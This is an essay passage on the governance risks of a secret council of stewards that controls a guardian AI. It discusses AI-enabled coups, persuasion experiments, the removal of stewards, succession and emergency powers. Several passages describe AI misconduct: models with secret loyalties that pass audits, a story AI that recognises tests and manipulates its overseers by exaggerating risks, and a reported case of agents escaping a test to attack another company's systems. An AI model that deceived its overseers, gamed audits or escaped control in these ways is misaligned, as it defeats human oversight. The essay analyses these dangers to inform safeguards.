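An ambitious person who controlled the AI would not need to corrupt the stewards. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed soldiers and dictators have needed officials, some of whom refuse to cooperate. AI systems could replace both the soldiers and the officials. Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup more likely: AI workers openly loyal to one leader or a small group, AI systems secretly loyal to someone, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

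By design, the reference council's guardian AI obeys any four stewards, and nobody else can use it. Forethought's recommendations are meant to stop anyone from gaining such control over an AI, so a proposer would have to explain why the stewards should have it from the start.

The remaining danger, secret loyalty, threatens the stewards as well as the public. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as a case in which someone has deliberately made an AI advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this. Forethought argues that an AI company's leaders are best placed to do this, particularly once AI systems do most of the company's research, because one generation of systems could then pass the loyalty on to the next. A guardian AI secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive might obey the stewards for years, slanting its advice in his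 favour and disobeying only when he needed it to.

Crude forms of secret loyalty already exist. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, researchers can train secret loyalties into openly available models that auditors do not detect when they see only the model's answers. Kwon and colleagues also mention a widely used model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. These cases fall far short of a coup, and outsiders were able to notice the behaviour in the second case because the model was in public use.

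*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, describes a committee much like a stewardship council. The scenario aims to be a realistic forecast, and the group says it is not a recommendation. In one of its two endings, a small oversight committee that includes the head of the leading AI company ends up controlling superintelligence. The group has since called that concentration of power less than desirable.

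A later story, set in much the same fictional world, describes how such a committee could fail. The company's chief executive makes the AI secretly loyal to himself before the government sets up an oversight committee. The committee includes officials and company representatives, votes on decisions, reports to the President and takes away the chief executive's special access. When some members think of seizing more power, the AI frightens them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Rival companies demand an audit, but the AI recognises the tests and passes them, and the committee members go on believing that they are in charge.

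A story can't show how likely this is. Members of the group guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become a dictator is between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that AI does not take over by itself. But the story gives anyone assessing a council a reason to ask who controlled the AI before the stewards arrived, because mixed membership and voting rules restrain the people on a committee but do nothing about a loyalty that somebody built into the AI beforehand.

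Forethought recommends many safeguards. Developers should train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. Several independent groups should test them, and auditors should see their internal workings and training data. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and avoid putting all AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary. Developers should also take a digital fingerprint of each model after training and store copies in several places, so that people can detect later tampering.

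The fingerprint and the training could work inside a secret project, but a fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already there when someone took it. Nearly everything else on the list requires outsiders who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but is reassured that other powerful people would resist. The reference council has no such people around it, and four of its stewards could abolish any safeguard they found inconvenient.

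### Persuasion by the guardian AI

An AI with no secret loyalty could still capture the stewards by persuading them. The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online.

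In three of the four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best of these persuaders could win £1,000. The AI competed with the experts but did not try to persuade them.

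The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. No individual persuader did better than the AI's average in the first two experiments. The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

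The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was wrong.

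In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence on average, and the AI increased them by 21 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 13 points to about 2, and the effect on donations had disappeared.

Stewards would know more about the issues than these participants did, and the AI's lead over its human rivals was somewhat smaller among better-informed participants, though still more than 5 points. Stewards would also know that they were talking to an AI and might be on their guard. But participants usually discussed an issue once and then returned to their ordinary lives, where they could hear other opinions, while stewards would consult the guardian AI for years. Hackenburg and colleagues did not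 test whether repeated conversations keep the effect from fading, so the decay they found offers little reassurance.

A steward with no second source is in an even worse position. If the guardian AI tells her that 37 facts favour closing a border, she can't check most of them without asking the AI, and the experiments suggest that she won't sense which ones are false. She may sincerely believe that she made up her own mind, whereas a corrupt steward has to know that she is doing something wrong.

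Even in secret, the council could use one safeguard suggested by the experiments and limit the guardian AI to short briefings, delivered slowly enough for the stewards to think of objections. This would probably help, but even the restricted AI in the experiments was about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater, and a superintelligence might not need many words to persuade them. The stewards could also record their opinions before and after each briefing, as the experimenters did. If they always moved towards the AI's view, that would be a warning sign, but it would also happen if the AI were always right. To tell the difference, they would need information that had not come from the AI.

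### When one channel reaches every steward

Seven stewards give more protection if someone has to capture them one at a time. Suppose each steward has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that exactly four are captured is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or 0.26 per cent. Adding the much smaller chances for five, six and seven brings the chance of a captured majority to about 0.3 per cent.

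Requiring more votes makes it harder for captured stewards to give orders but easier for them to block orders. Under a consensus rule like Harms's, one captured steward is enough to block an order. If each of the seven stewards independently has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent.

| Votes needed to act | Captured stewards can give an order | Captured stewards can block one | Either, if one channel captures all seven together |
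|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 6 | Under 0.001% | 15% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% | 10% |

The last column assumes that a single channel has a 10 per cent chance of capturing all seven stewards at once. The guardian AI is the obvious channel, since they all rely on it, and a common host could be another. Under this assumption, seven stewards are no safer than one, and changing the voting rule does not change the risk.

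A real council would face both kinds of danger. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI captures every steward, and each steward otherwise has the same independent 10 per cent risk as before, the chance of a captured majority rises from 0.3 to about 1.3 per cent. Requiring five votes would reduce it only to about 1 per cent. To reduce the risk further, the stewards would need advisers who did not depend on the guardian AI or on the council's host, and each adviser would be another person who knew the secret.

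## Replacing and removing stewards

Once someone has bribed, blackmailed or persuaded four stewards, it is too late for better advisers to help, and the council needs a way to remove those four.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought how to remove rulers mattered more than how to choose them. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he complained that Plato had led political theorists to ask who should rule, which invites answers such as "the wise" or "the workers". Popper wanted them to ask how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He repeated the argument in an article for The Economist, which the magazine later reprinted as *From the archives* (1988), and used it to defend two-party politics. He argued that voters can throw out a single governing party, whereas under proportional representation a party that loses votes may stay in office by joining the next coalition,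 and the partners can blame one another for failures.

Popper's defence of democracy requires voters to know only that they have had enough of their rulers, so Brennan's complaints about voters' ignorance damage it less than a defence that relies on their wisdom. But like Dahl's argument from learning, Popper's defence offers little against a mistake that kills everyone. It also does little for a minority whose mistreatment most voters don't mind.

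Nobody outside the reference council could ask for a dismissal, so a steward would leave only if she died or resigned, or if the other stewards, the council's hosts or the AI forced her out.

A good rule for dismissals within the council is hard to write. If four of seven votes are enough, honest stewards can remove a thief, but a dishonest four can also remove the other three and replace them with friends. If a dismissal takes six votes, a thief with one ally is safe. Many constitutions avoid this dilemma by giving the decision to a different body. In the United States, for example, the House of Representatives impeaches federal judges and the Senate tries them.

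### Life tenure, fixed terms and other arrangements

A steward who served for life would not need to please anyone, which is the usual argument for giving judges life tenure. But her colleagues could not remove her if she became senile or cruel, and a guardian AI that was good at medicine might keep her alive for a very long time.

Fixed terms would limit the damage if somebody enforced them. China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two five-year terms, and Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao both left the presidency on time. In March 2018, under Xi Jinping, the legislature abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to two. The presidency is the least powerful of the Chinese leader's main posts, and the post of party leader never had a formal limit, so the vote removed less of a constraint than it seemed to. Even so, the limit lasted only until a leader wanted to stay and had the votes to change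 it, and four stewards could change their own limit without telling anyone.

Switzerland's government also has seven members, and the presidency rotates among them every year. Parliament elects the members to four-year terms and has refused to re-elect a sitting member only four times since 1848. Members mostly leave when they choose, but they know that parliament can drop them. The reference council could easily copy the rotating presidency, but without a parliament that can drop members, rotation would only change which steward presided.

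An outside appointer, such as a president who knew the secret, could dismiss a bad steward, but he could also dismiss a good one who refused to help him. He would still know the secret after leaving office, and somebody would have to tell his successor.

Co-optation, in which the remaining stewards choose each replacement, avoids these leaks. It also lets a faction of four on a council of seven keep its seats, though less securely than it seems. If one of the four dies first, the council splits three to three, and neither side has the four votes needed to choose her successor. If an opponent dies first, the four choose a fifth ally and can then lose any one member without losing their majority. If all seven stewards are equally likely to die next, the faction has a 57 per cent chance of losing its majority at the next death and a 43 per cent chance of making it nearly permanent. If the four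 could dismiss an opponent, they could choose a fifth ally without taking that risk.

### Naming an heir

A ruler who names an heir gives the heir a reason to want him dead. If he names nobody, his supporters may fight one another when he dies, or desert him earlier for whoever looks likely to succeed him. The political scientist John Herz described this crown-prince problem in dictatorships in 1952, and the economist Gordon Tullock developed the idea in *Autocracy* (1987).

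European monarchies found a partial solution in primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits. The heir is usually young enough to wait, and the nobles know whom to support. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell tested this explanation in 2014 with data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs under primogeniture were less likely to be overthrown than those under other rules, such as election by the nobles. In 2020 they studied civil wars in 28 states over the same period. They looked at monarchs who died naturally, because a violent death might have resulted from a conflict that had already begun. Successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, but by much less where the eldest son inherited.

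Modern dictatorships look steadier. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime outlived the dictator in 92 per cent of cases. Because these rulers were secure enough to die in office, the figure probably overstates how well dictatorships in general survive the loss of a leader. In a 2017 study, Frantz and Elizabeth Stein also found fewer coup attempts in dictatorships that had formal rules of succession.

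This research supports having a clear succession rule, but it measures whether regimes survive, not whether they govern well. Primogeniture keeps the peace partly because nobody can argue about who the eldest son is. A council of guardians has to choose its successors for their wisdom, which people can dispute indefinitely.

A council has less to fear from impatient heirs than a king does, because each heir would inherit only one of the seven seats. But one seat can be decisive when the council is split four to three. If a steward in the majority has named an heir who agrees with the minority, the minority would gain control of the AI when she died.

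Each steward could secretly name a successor in a sealed letter, to be opened when the steward dies. An heir who doesn't know about the choice has no reason to hasten the succession. Sultan Qaboos of Oman left such a letter, and when he died in January 2020 his family opened it and installed his cousin Haitham the next day. The arrangement would depend, as it did in Oman, on the survivors choosing to honour the letter.

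### What former stewards know

A steward who left would still know that the council exists, whereas a former minister knows only some of the secrets of a publicly known government. Each departure would therefore add to the number of people who could expose the council without risking a seat on it.

The number of former stewards depends on how long they serve. The table assumes that each lives for 20 years after leaving and has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of telling the public.

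| Length of service | Former stewards alive at any time | Chance that at least one talks within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 0 | None |
| 20 years | 7 | 30% |
| 10 years | 14 | 50% |
| 4 years | 35 | 83% |
| 1 year | 140 | Over 99% |

Nobody has good data on how often people in a former steward's position leak, so the table is more useful for comparing terms of office than for predicting leaks. A proposer could say that 0.5 per cent is far too high. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed conspiracies, including the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, to estimate that about four in a million conspirators talk each year. That rate would cut the risk in the bottom row to less than 1 per cent. But Grimes counted whole workforces, some tens of thousands strong, and most of those employees probably knew nothing worth revealing, while a former steward would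 know everything.

Short terms are among the best protections against a bad steward, but they are the hardest to combine with secrecy, because everyone who leaves still knows the secret. The council would therefore be under pressure to let nobody leave. It might keep retired stewards on as advisers, give them comfortable pensions or have the AI watch them. Ordinary secret services can also go to court. In 1980 the US Supreme Court let the government take the earnings of Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, from a book he had published without submitting it for review. The council could not sue anyone without confirming that it existed, so if money and appeals to duty failed, it would be left with threats or worse.

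Dismissing a steward for misconduct would be riskier still, because she would leave with a grievance. Her colleagues might sensibly decide that tolerating a little theft was safer than dismissing her. Because she would know this too, she could steal more.

### Venice

In his Santiago lecture, Dahl claimed that nobody had found a satisfactory way to identify, recruit and train guardians, or to remove unsatisfactory ones from the highest positions. He added that rulers with so much power are prone to folly because the people who bring them information distort it. A ruler who should leave office may therefore learn the reasons only after everyone else has.

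Venice is the best counterexample. In 1297 its Great Council began to close its membership to new families, and a hereditary nobility governed the city until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797. At its largest, the Great Council had over 2,000 members. They chose the doge, the head of state, for life, by a procedure dating from 1268 that mixed lots with votes:

- The council drew 30 of its members by lot, and a second draw reduced them to nine.
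- The nine elected 40 people, whom another draw reduced to 12.
- The 12 elected 25, whom another draw reduced to nine.
- The nine elected 45, whom a final draw reduced to 11.
- The 11 elected 41, and those 41 elected the doge, who needed at least 25 votes.

The draws made it hard for a faction to plan ahead. Each group of nine needed seven votes to approve a name. A faction with 60 per cent of the people in the draw would win seven or more of the nine places only about 23 per cent of the time. In 2007 the computer scientists Miranda Mowbray and Dieter Gollmann found that the procedure gave minorities some opportunities, favoured popular candidates and offered some resistance to bribery.

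Venice could also remove its officeholders. In 1355 the authorities beheaded Doge Marino Faliero for plotting to make himself a prince, and in 1457 the Council of Ten forced Doge Francesco Foscari to abdicate after 34 years. The Ten handled state security and did much of their work in secret, so they resemble a stewardship council more than the doge does. But the nobility knew who they were, and members served for one year and could not serve again immediately. When many nobles decided in 1582 that the Ten had become too powerful, the Great Council refused to elect the extra members who usually sat with them, and the Ten lost much of their control over finance and foreign policy.

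Dahl did not discuss these institutions in the lecture. He said only that the conditions that made Venice possible had disappeared and were unlikely to return in the twentieth century or the next. One of those conditions was probably the small size of the ruling group. A few thousand nobles in one city could know one another, and many of them depended on the same trade, so they could recognise a bad doge and had a shared reason to act. After his remarks on Venice, Dahl turned to totalitarian states, which had shown how much more damage a modern government could do.

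Venice is good evidence against the claim that guardians can never remove one another, but it is a poor model for the reference council. Venice's Council of Ten answered to a body about 200 times its size, whereas the seven stewards answer to nobody. Venice also solved the problem only for the nobility, since the city's more than 100,000 other residents had no lawful way to dismiss anyone.

### Iran

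Iran has written guardianship into its constitution. In lectures in 1970, Ruhollah Khomeini argued that a qualified religious scholar should govern until the return of the twelfth Imam, whom Shia Muslims believe to be in hiding. This doctrine is called the guardianship of the jurist. Since the 1979 revolution, a Supreme Leader has held the role of governing scholar for life.

The public elects 88 clerics to Iran's Assembly of Experts, which chooses the Supreme Leader, supervises him and may remove him if he becomes unfit. It has never removed one. Candidates for the Assembly need the approval of the Guardian Council. The Leader appoints six of the Council's 12 members, and parliament elects the other six from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints. The Leader's appointees therefore help decide who can supervise and remove him. In 2024 the Council barred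 Hassan Rouhani, a former president who had sat in the Assembly for more than twenty years, from running for it again.

In 1985, Iran's Assembly of Experts chose Hossein-Ali Montazeri, a senior cleric, to succeed Khomeini as Leader. Montazeri objected when the government executed thousands of political prisoners in 1988, and Khomeini forced him out the following March. Khomeini died in June 1989, and the Assembly chose Ali Khamenei, then the president. The constitution still required the Leader to be a marja, the highest rank of Shia religious authority, and Khamenei was not one. A revision that summer dropped the requirement. According to Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months*, some senior clerics questioned his credentials, and an influential society of seminary teachers declared him a marja only in 1994.

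American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and on 8 March the Assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. According to Reuters' *Who is Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader?* (2026), the new Leader was a mid-ranking cleric who had never held a formal government post, but he had influence as his father's gatekeeper and support within the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. Singh's *All about Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new Supreme leader after Ali Khamenei* lists Khomeini's grandson Hassan among the other contenders. The Guardian Council had barred Hassan Khomeini from joining the Assembly ten years earlier.

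The vote took place in wartime, five days after an Israeli strike hit the building where the Assembly was due to meet. The Media Line's *Mojtaba Khamenei Named Iran’s Supreme Leader After Reported Israeli Strike Injury* quotes a member who said that more than two thirds of the Assembly attended and nearly 85 per cent of them voted for Mojtaba. He also said that some members in the same city had not heard about the meeting. The broadcaster Iran International, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the Revolutionary Guards had put heavy pressure on the Assembly, according to ABP Live's *Mojtaba Khamenei Elected Iran's Next Supreme Leader By Assembly Of Experts*.

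By early December 2026 the new Leader had still not appeared in public. He issues written messages, and officials say he is well and stays hidden for security reasons. If he were unable to serve, the Assembly could declare this and a temporary council would take over, but Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* found no official announcement that this had happened. The society that had promoted his father declared Mojtaba a marja, and Gulf News reports that one of its reasons was that the Assembly had chosen him as Leader.

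Few constitutions would work well while an enemy was killing the head of state and bombing the electors, but Iran still had a new Leader within nine days. That is a success by the standards of the research on succession, but it fails Dahl's standard because in both successions the system adjusted the qualifications to fit the man, and it has never used its means of dismissal. Iranians can at least ask who is exercising the Leader's powers, whereas nobody could ask this about the reference council if its stewards lost control of it to their guards.

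### When the legal power to dismiss is not enough

In 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, belonged to a non-profit whose directors had a duty to humanity, not to investors, and a clear legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

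One reading of Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI is that financial interests prevailed over a safeguard the first time anybody used it. Another is that the directors acted hastily and never gave the staff a convincing reason. A law firm's review in 2024 found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. On either reading, the vote to remove him did little to settle the matter, because the directors needed the cooperation of people who did not accept their decision.

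The stewards would need cooperation from engineers and guards, but an obedient guardian AI would make them less dependent on it. If four stewards dismissed a fifth, the AI would stop taking her orders, whatever the engineers thought. This would help an honest majority remove a thief, but it would be just as useful to a dishonest majority, since the staff could not reverse a purge by revolting.

Altman was still chief executive in late 2026. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) preserves these powers as long as the Foundation holds a special class of share.

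The OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board have almost the same members, so if the Foundation dismissed the company's directors, its own directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. OpenAI agreed that by late October 2026 it would have a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, found that OpenAI had not named one by September, although it had added two bank executives to both boards. That month the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the Foundation's board and its safety committee, so he may be the second director.

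The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, at first declined to say whether it had ever held back a model. He later testified in court that it had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside knows when or why it made these requests. It is also unclear what the committee knew before July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face.

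Outsiders could act without the directors. In November, California's Attorney General sued both the Foundation and the Group over the attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI disputes the allegations and told CBS News that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state is seeking court orders and penalties but is not asking for the directors to be replaced.

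### Twenty generations of stewards

A small risk of capture in each generation becomes a large one if a council lasts long enough. Suppose that each generation of stewards has a 5 per cent chance of producing a captured majority, independently of the others. Over twenty generations, the chance of at least one captured majority is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Twenty generations of 25 years each would last 500 years, roughly as long as Venice's closed nobility ruled.

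Capture matters more because it can outlast the captured stewards. A captured majority that chooses its own successors can keep control indefinitely, particularly once it has five votes. Bad rulers can also win power in a democracy and bend the rules in their own favour, but their opponents have some chance of removing them.

The table shows how much that chance matters. If *c* is the chance of capture and *r* is the chance of removing a captured majority in each generation, the council is captured for a share *c*/(*c* + *r*) of the time in the long run. With *c* at 5 per cent and *r* at 50 per cent, that share is about 9 per cent.

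| Chance of capture per generation | Chance of removing a captured majority per generation | Captured at generation 5 | Captured at generation 20 | Captured at generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | None | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 32% | 33% |
| 5% | 50% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The second row describes a council that is five times as hard to capture, perhaps because its founders chose and protected the stewards unusually well. It is the safest of the four for the first nine generations. After that, the council in the bottom row is safer, although its stewards are no more honest than those in the top row. This illustrates Popper's argument that, over a long enough period, being able to remove bad rulers matters more than choosing good ones.

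The percentages in the table are invented, and real risks would not stay constant for centuries. A proposer could also fairly use the table to argue that a council could rely on careful selection if it needed to last only thirty years, until the world had found a better arrangement. The founders would then have to explain what would make the stewards leave at the end of that time.

### An AI that outlives its founders

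Human successors drift from the founders' intentions, but a guardian AI might not. The founders could build the council's purpose into the AI and have it refuse any order that violated that purpose. Then, even if corrupt stewards held all seven seats, they would be unable to use the AI to rob anyone.

This reply is serious because it would make the council's membership matter much less. But it works only if engineers can give an AI a lasting purpose and rule out a secret loyalty. The AI would also need repairs and upgrades over the centuries, and the people who carried out this work could alter its purpose.

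After a hundred years, no steward would have met a founder. A new steward who wanted to know what the founders had meant, or how earlier councils had read their instructions, would have to ask the AI. A paper archive that the AI could not alter would help her check its answers. But a phrase such as "protect humanity" has to be interpreted in each new situation, and an AI that interprets its own instructions can, like Asimov's Machines, change what they require while the wording stays the same.

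The founders' purpose might also be wrong, which was Sparrow's worry about an AI with fixed motives. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation has the right to bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution should lapse after that long. Jefferson himself owned slaves, and if he and his contemporaries had built their values into a permanent guardian, it might still be returning people who escaped slavery to their owners.

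Somebody therefore needs the power to amend the AI's purpose. If any four of the seven stewards can amend it, capturing four is again enough to capture the AI. If all seven must agree, one stubborn or bribed steward could stop the others from correcting a terrible mistake. If the AI can amend its own purpose, it rules instead of the stewards.

Germany's constitution does not allow amendments to its guarantee of human dignity or its basic principles of democracy. But under its last article, the whole constitution lapses when the German people freely adopt a new one. The founders of a stewardship council could leave the public the same power, but people could use that power only if they knew about the AI and could make the AI obey them.

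## Redesigning the council so that its power can be recalled

In Dahl's terms, the stewards would become delegates if the people they govern could take their power back. Somebody outside the council would have to know that it exists, be able to tell when it misuses its power, and be able to give an order to stop the council that the guardian AI will obey. The drawbacks are that more people learn the secret, decisions take longer, and anyone who can stop the AI for a good reason can also stop it for a bad one. A proposer might say that these drawbacks are too serious in an emergency, and suggest a council that rules in secret only until the danger has passed.

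### An emergency that could justify guardians

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the kind of emergency such a council would need. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

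Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

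Bostrom's argument supports a proposer's case for both speed and secrecy. A dangerous discovery could leave only hours or days to respond, so the protection would have to be in place beforehand. Explaining the danger could also spread it. In Bostrom's story, the physicist who discovers the easy bomb cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why.

However, only the recipe for the bomb has to stay secret in that story. The measures Bostrom considers, constant surveillance and strong global government, would be hard to hide. He also says his argument favours only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. That could justify stopping a home-made plague, but not closing a border over the objections of half the population. And if nearly everyone wants such acts stopped, a proposer could openly ask them for the power to do it. The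 best answer is that they may not agree in time. Bostrom expects wide support for drastic measures after the loss of a few cities, but thinks the will to act may never appear without such a warning.

He admits that a surveillance system built in advance and left on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring consent from several independent parties before the system can operate, and showing each decision-maker only the information she needs. In the reference council, by contrast, any four stewards can use all of the AI's power and knowledge.

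For the council to be temporary, the emergency must also end. On Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when people can afford a defence against it or lose the ability to make the dangerous thing. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and the case for the council remains too.

### The Roman dictatorship

The early Roman Republic granted emergency power for a limited time. When a crisis was too much for the two consuls, the elected heads of government, one of them named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator had to deal with one stated problem and then resign, and his duty was to restore the constitution to normal working rather than improve it. The six-month limit that applied to Cincinnatus was traditional, though some historians doubt it was ever a fixed rule. The other magistrates stayed in office under the dictator, and he needed the Senate's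 permission to spend public money.

In 363 BC the Romans appointed a dictator, Lucius Manlius, to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual against plague. He started raising an army for a war he wanted to fight. Anyone in Rome could see that this went beyond his task, which helped his opponents force him to resign before he could march. He faced prosecution the following year.

The dictatorship fell out of use at the end of the third century BC, and when it returned it had little in common with the old office except the name. In 82 BC Lucius Cornelius Sulla, who had just won a civil war, had an assembly make him dictator to rewrite the laws, with no time limit and immunity for everything he did. He had many of his opponents killed, changed the constitution and eventually resigned. Julius Caesar held the dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC, received it for ten years in 46, and took it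 for life early in 44, shortly before a group of senators murdered him.

According to Rost, the pressures on early dictators helped to make them resign. The same pressures could not force out Sulla or Caesar, because nobody in Rome could resist their armies. A guardian AI that obeyed the stewards would put them in Sulla's position from their first day, and they would leave only if they chose to, as he did.

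### Who decides that the emergency is over

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied how the United States, Britain, France and Germany had used emergency power, and concluded that no government could survive a threat to the nation's life without it. But he set eleven conditions on its use. Among them, the people who will hold the power must never decide when the emergency begins or ends, and nobody should start emergency rule without first providing for its end. Germany's constitution of 1919 shows how such limits can be undermined. It let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency, and parliament could demand that he restore them, but he could dissolve parliament.

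John Dean's *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency* (2002) reports Rossiter's finding that each national crisis had left the United States a little less democratic than before. Dean, a former White House counsel, concluded that legislators should write emergency laws in advance, because people write bad laws when they are frightened.

The reference council breaks Rossiter's rule about endings unusually badly, because only the stewards can see whether the danger has passed. Suppose they promise to disband once the world is safe from home-made plagues. Five years later there has been no plague, and they announce to one another that the guardian AI has stopped four plots. If they would have said this whether or not there were any plots, the announcement is no evidence that there were. They may sincerely believe it, because their information comes from the AI.

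The emergency would therefore have to end on a set date unless the legislature extended it. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. An ordinary majority is enough for the first extension, but later ones need 60 per cent. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a similar rising threshold that reaches 80 per cent, so that a small minority can eventually end an emergency that most politicians have got used to. The council's founders could copy this and build the AI to stop acting unless the legislature renews its authorisation. The legislators would need evidence that does not come from the AI, such as seized laboratory equipment or reports from public health agencies.

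The drawback is that they might refuse when the danger is real, and with a black ball one refusal could lead to millions of deaths. The founders could reduce the risk by withdrawing the AI from one duty or region at a time and watching what happened, though that doesn't help if a single missed attack would be fatal everywhere. A proposer who thinks this is too dangerous has to accept that the stewards will decide how long the emergency lasts.

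A legislature that votes on renewing the council must know that it exists. The founders could instead brief only a small committee of legislators. Voters could at least dismiss these legislators, but would not know what the committee was approving.

### Citizens chosen by lot

As a remedy for de facto guardianship, Dahl proposed in *Democracy and Its Critics* that panels of perhaps a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, each spend about a year on one issue, such as nuclear strategy. The panels could meet remotely, hold hearings and commission research, with specialists to advise them. Another panel could choose which issues to examine. Dahl wanted the panels to supplement elected legislatures, not replace them.

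A larger panel is more likely to include people from small groups. If seasonal workers make up 1 per cent of the population, a fair draw of seven people leaves them out 93 per cent of the time. A panel of a thousand would have about ten of them, enough to explain how a closed border affects a family that lives on harvest wages. Most people invited to such panels decline, so organisers adjust the draw for characteristics such as age and education, but this can't correct for every difference between people who accept and people who don't.

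Smaller exercises suggest that ordinary people can handle questions about AI. In 2019 researchers in Britain asked two citizens' juries of 18 people whether they would accept a more accurate AI that could not explain itself. After a few days, the jurors sensibly distinguished between uses. They mostly accepted such an AI for diagnosing a stroke, but gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy when the AI was screening job applicants or helping to decide what happened to offenders. In 2023 Stanford University and Meta brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to deliberate about chatbots. In 2024 Belgium gave 60 randomly chosen residents three weekends to advise on European AI policy.

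None of these groups could make anyone follow its advice, and none had to choose between a small chance of losing everybody and a large chance of losing a quarter of the population. The evidence shows that people chosen by lot can weigh what they want from AI, but it gives little indication of how they would judge secret intelligence or a briefing from a superintelligence.

A panel that takes a year cannot respond to an outbreak, but it could decide beforehand how much loss of livelihood to accept for a given reduction in risk, and the AI could apply that decision in an hour. This would leave the moral question to people with a better claim to speak for the public. Whoever briefs the panel would still have great influence over it, so the panel would need the right to call its own witnesses. The panel could not work at all for a council whose existence is secret.

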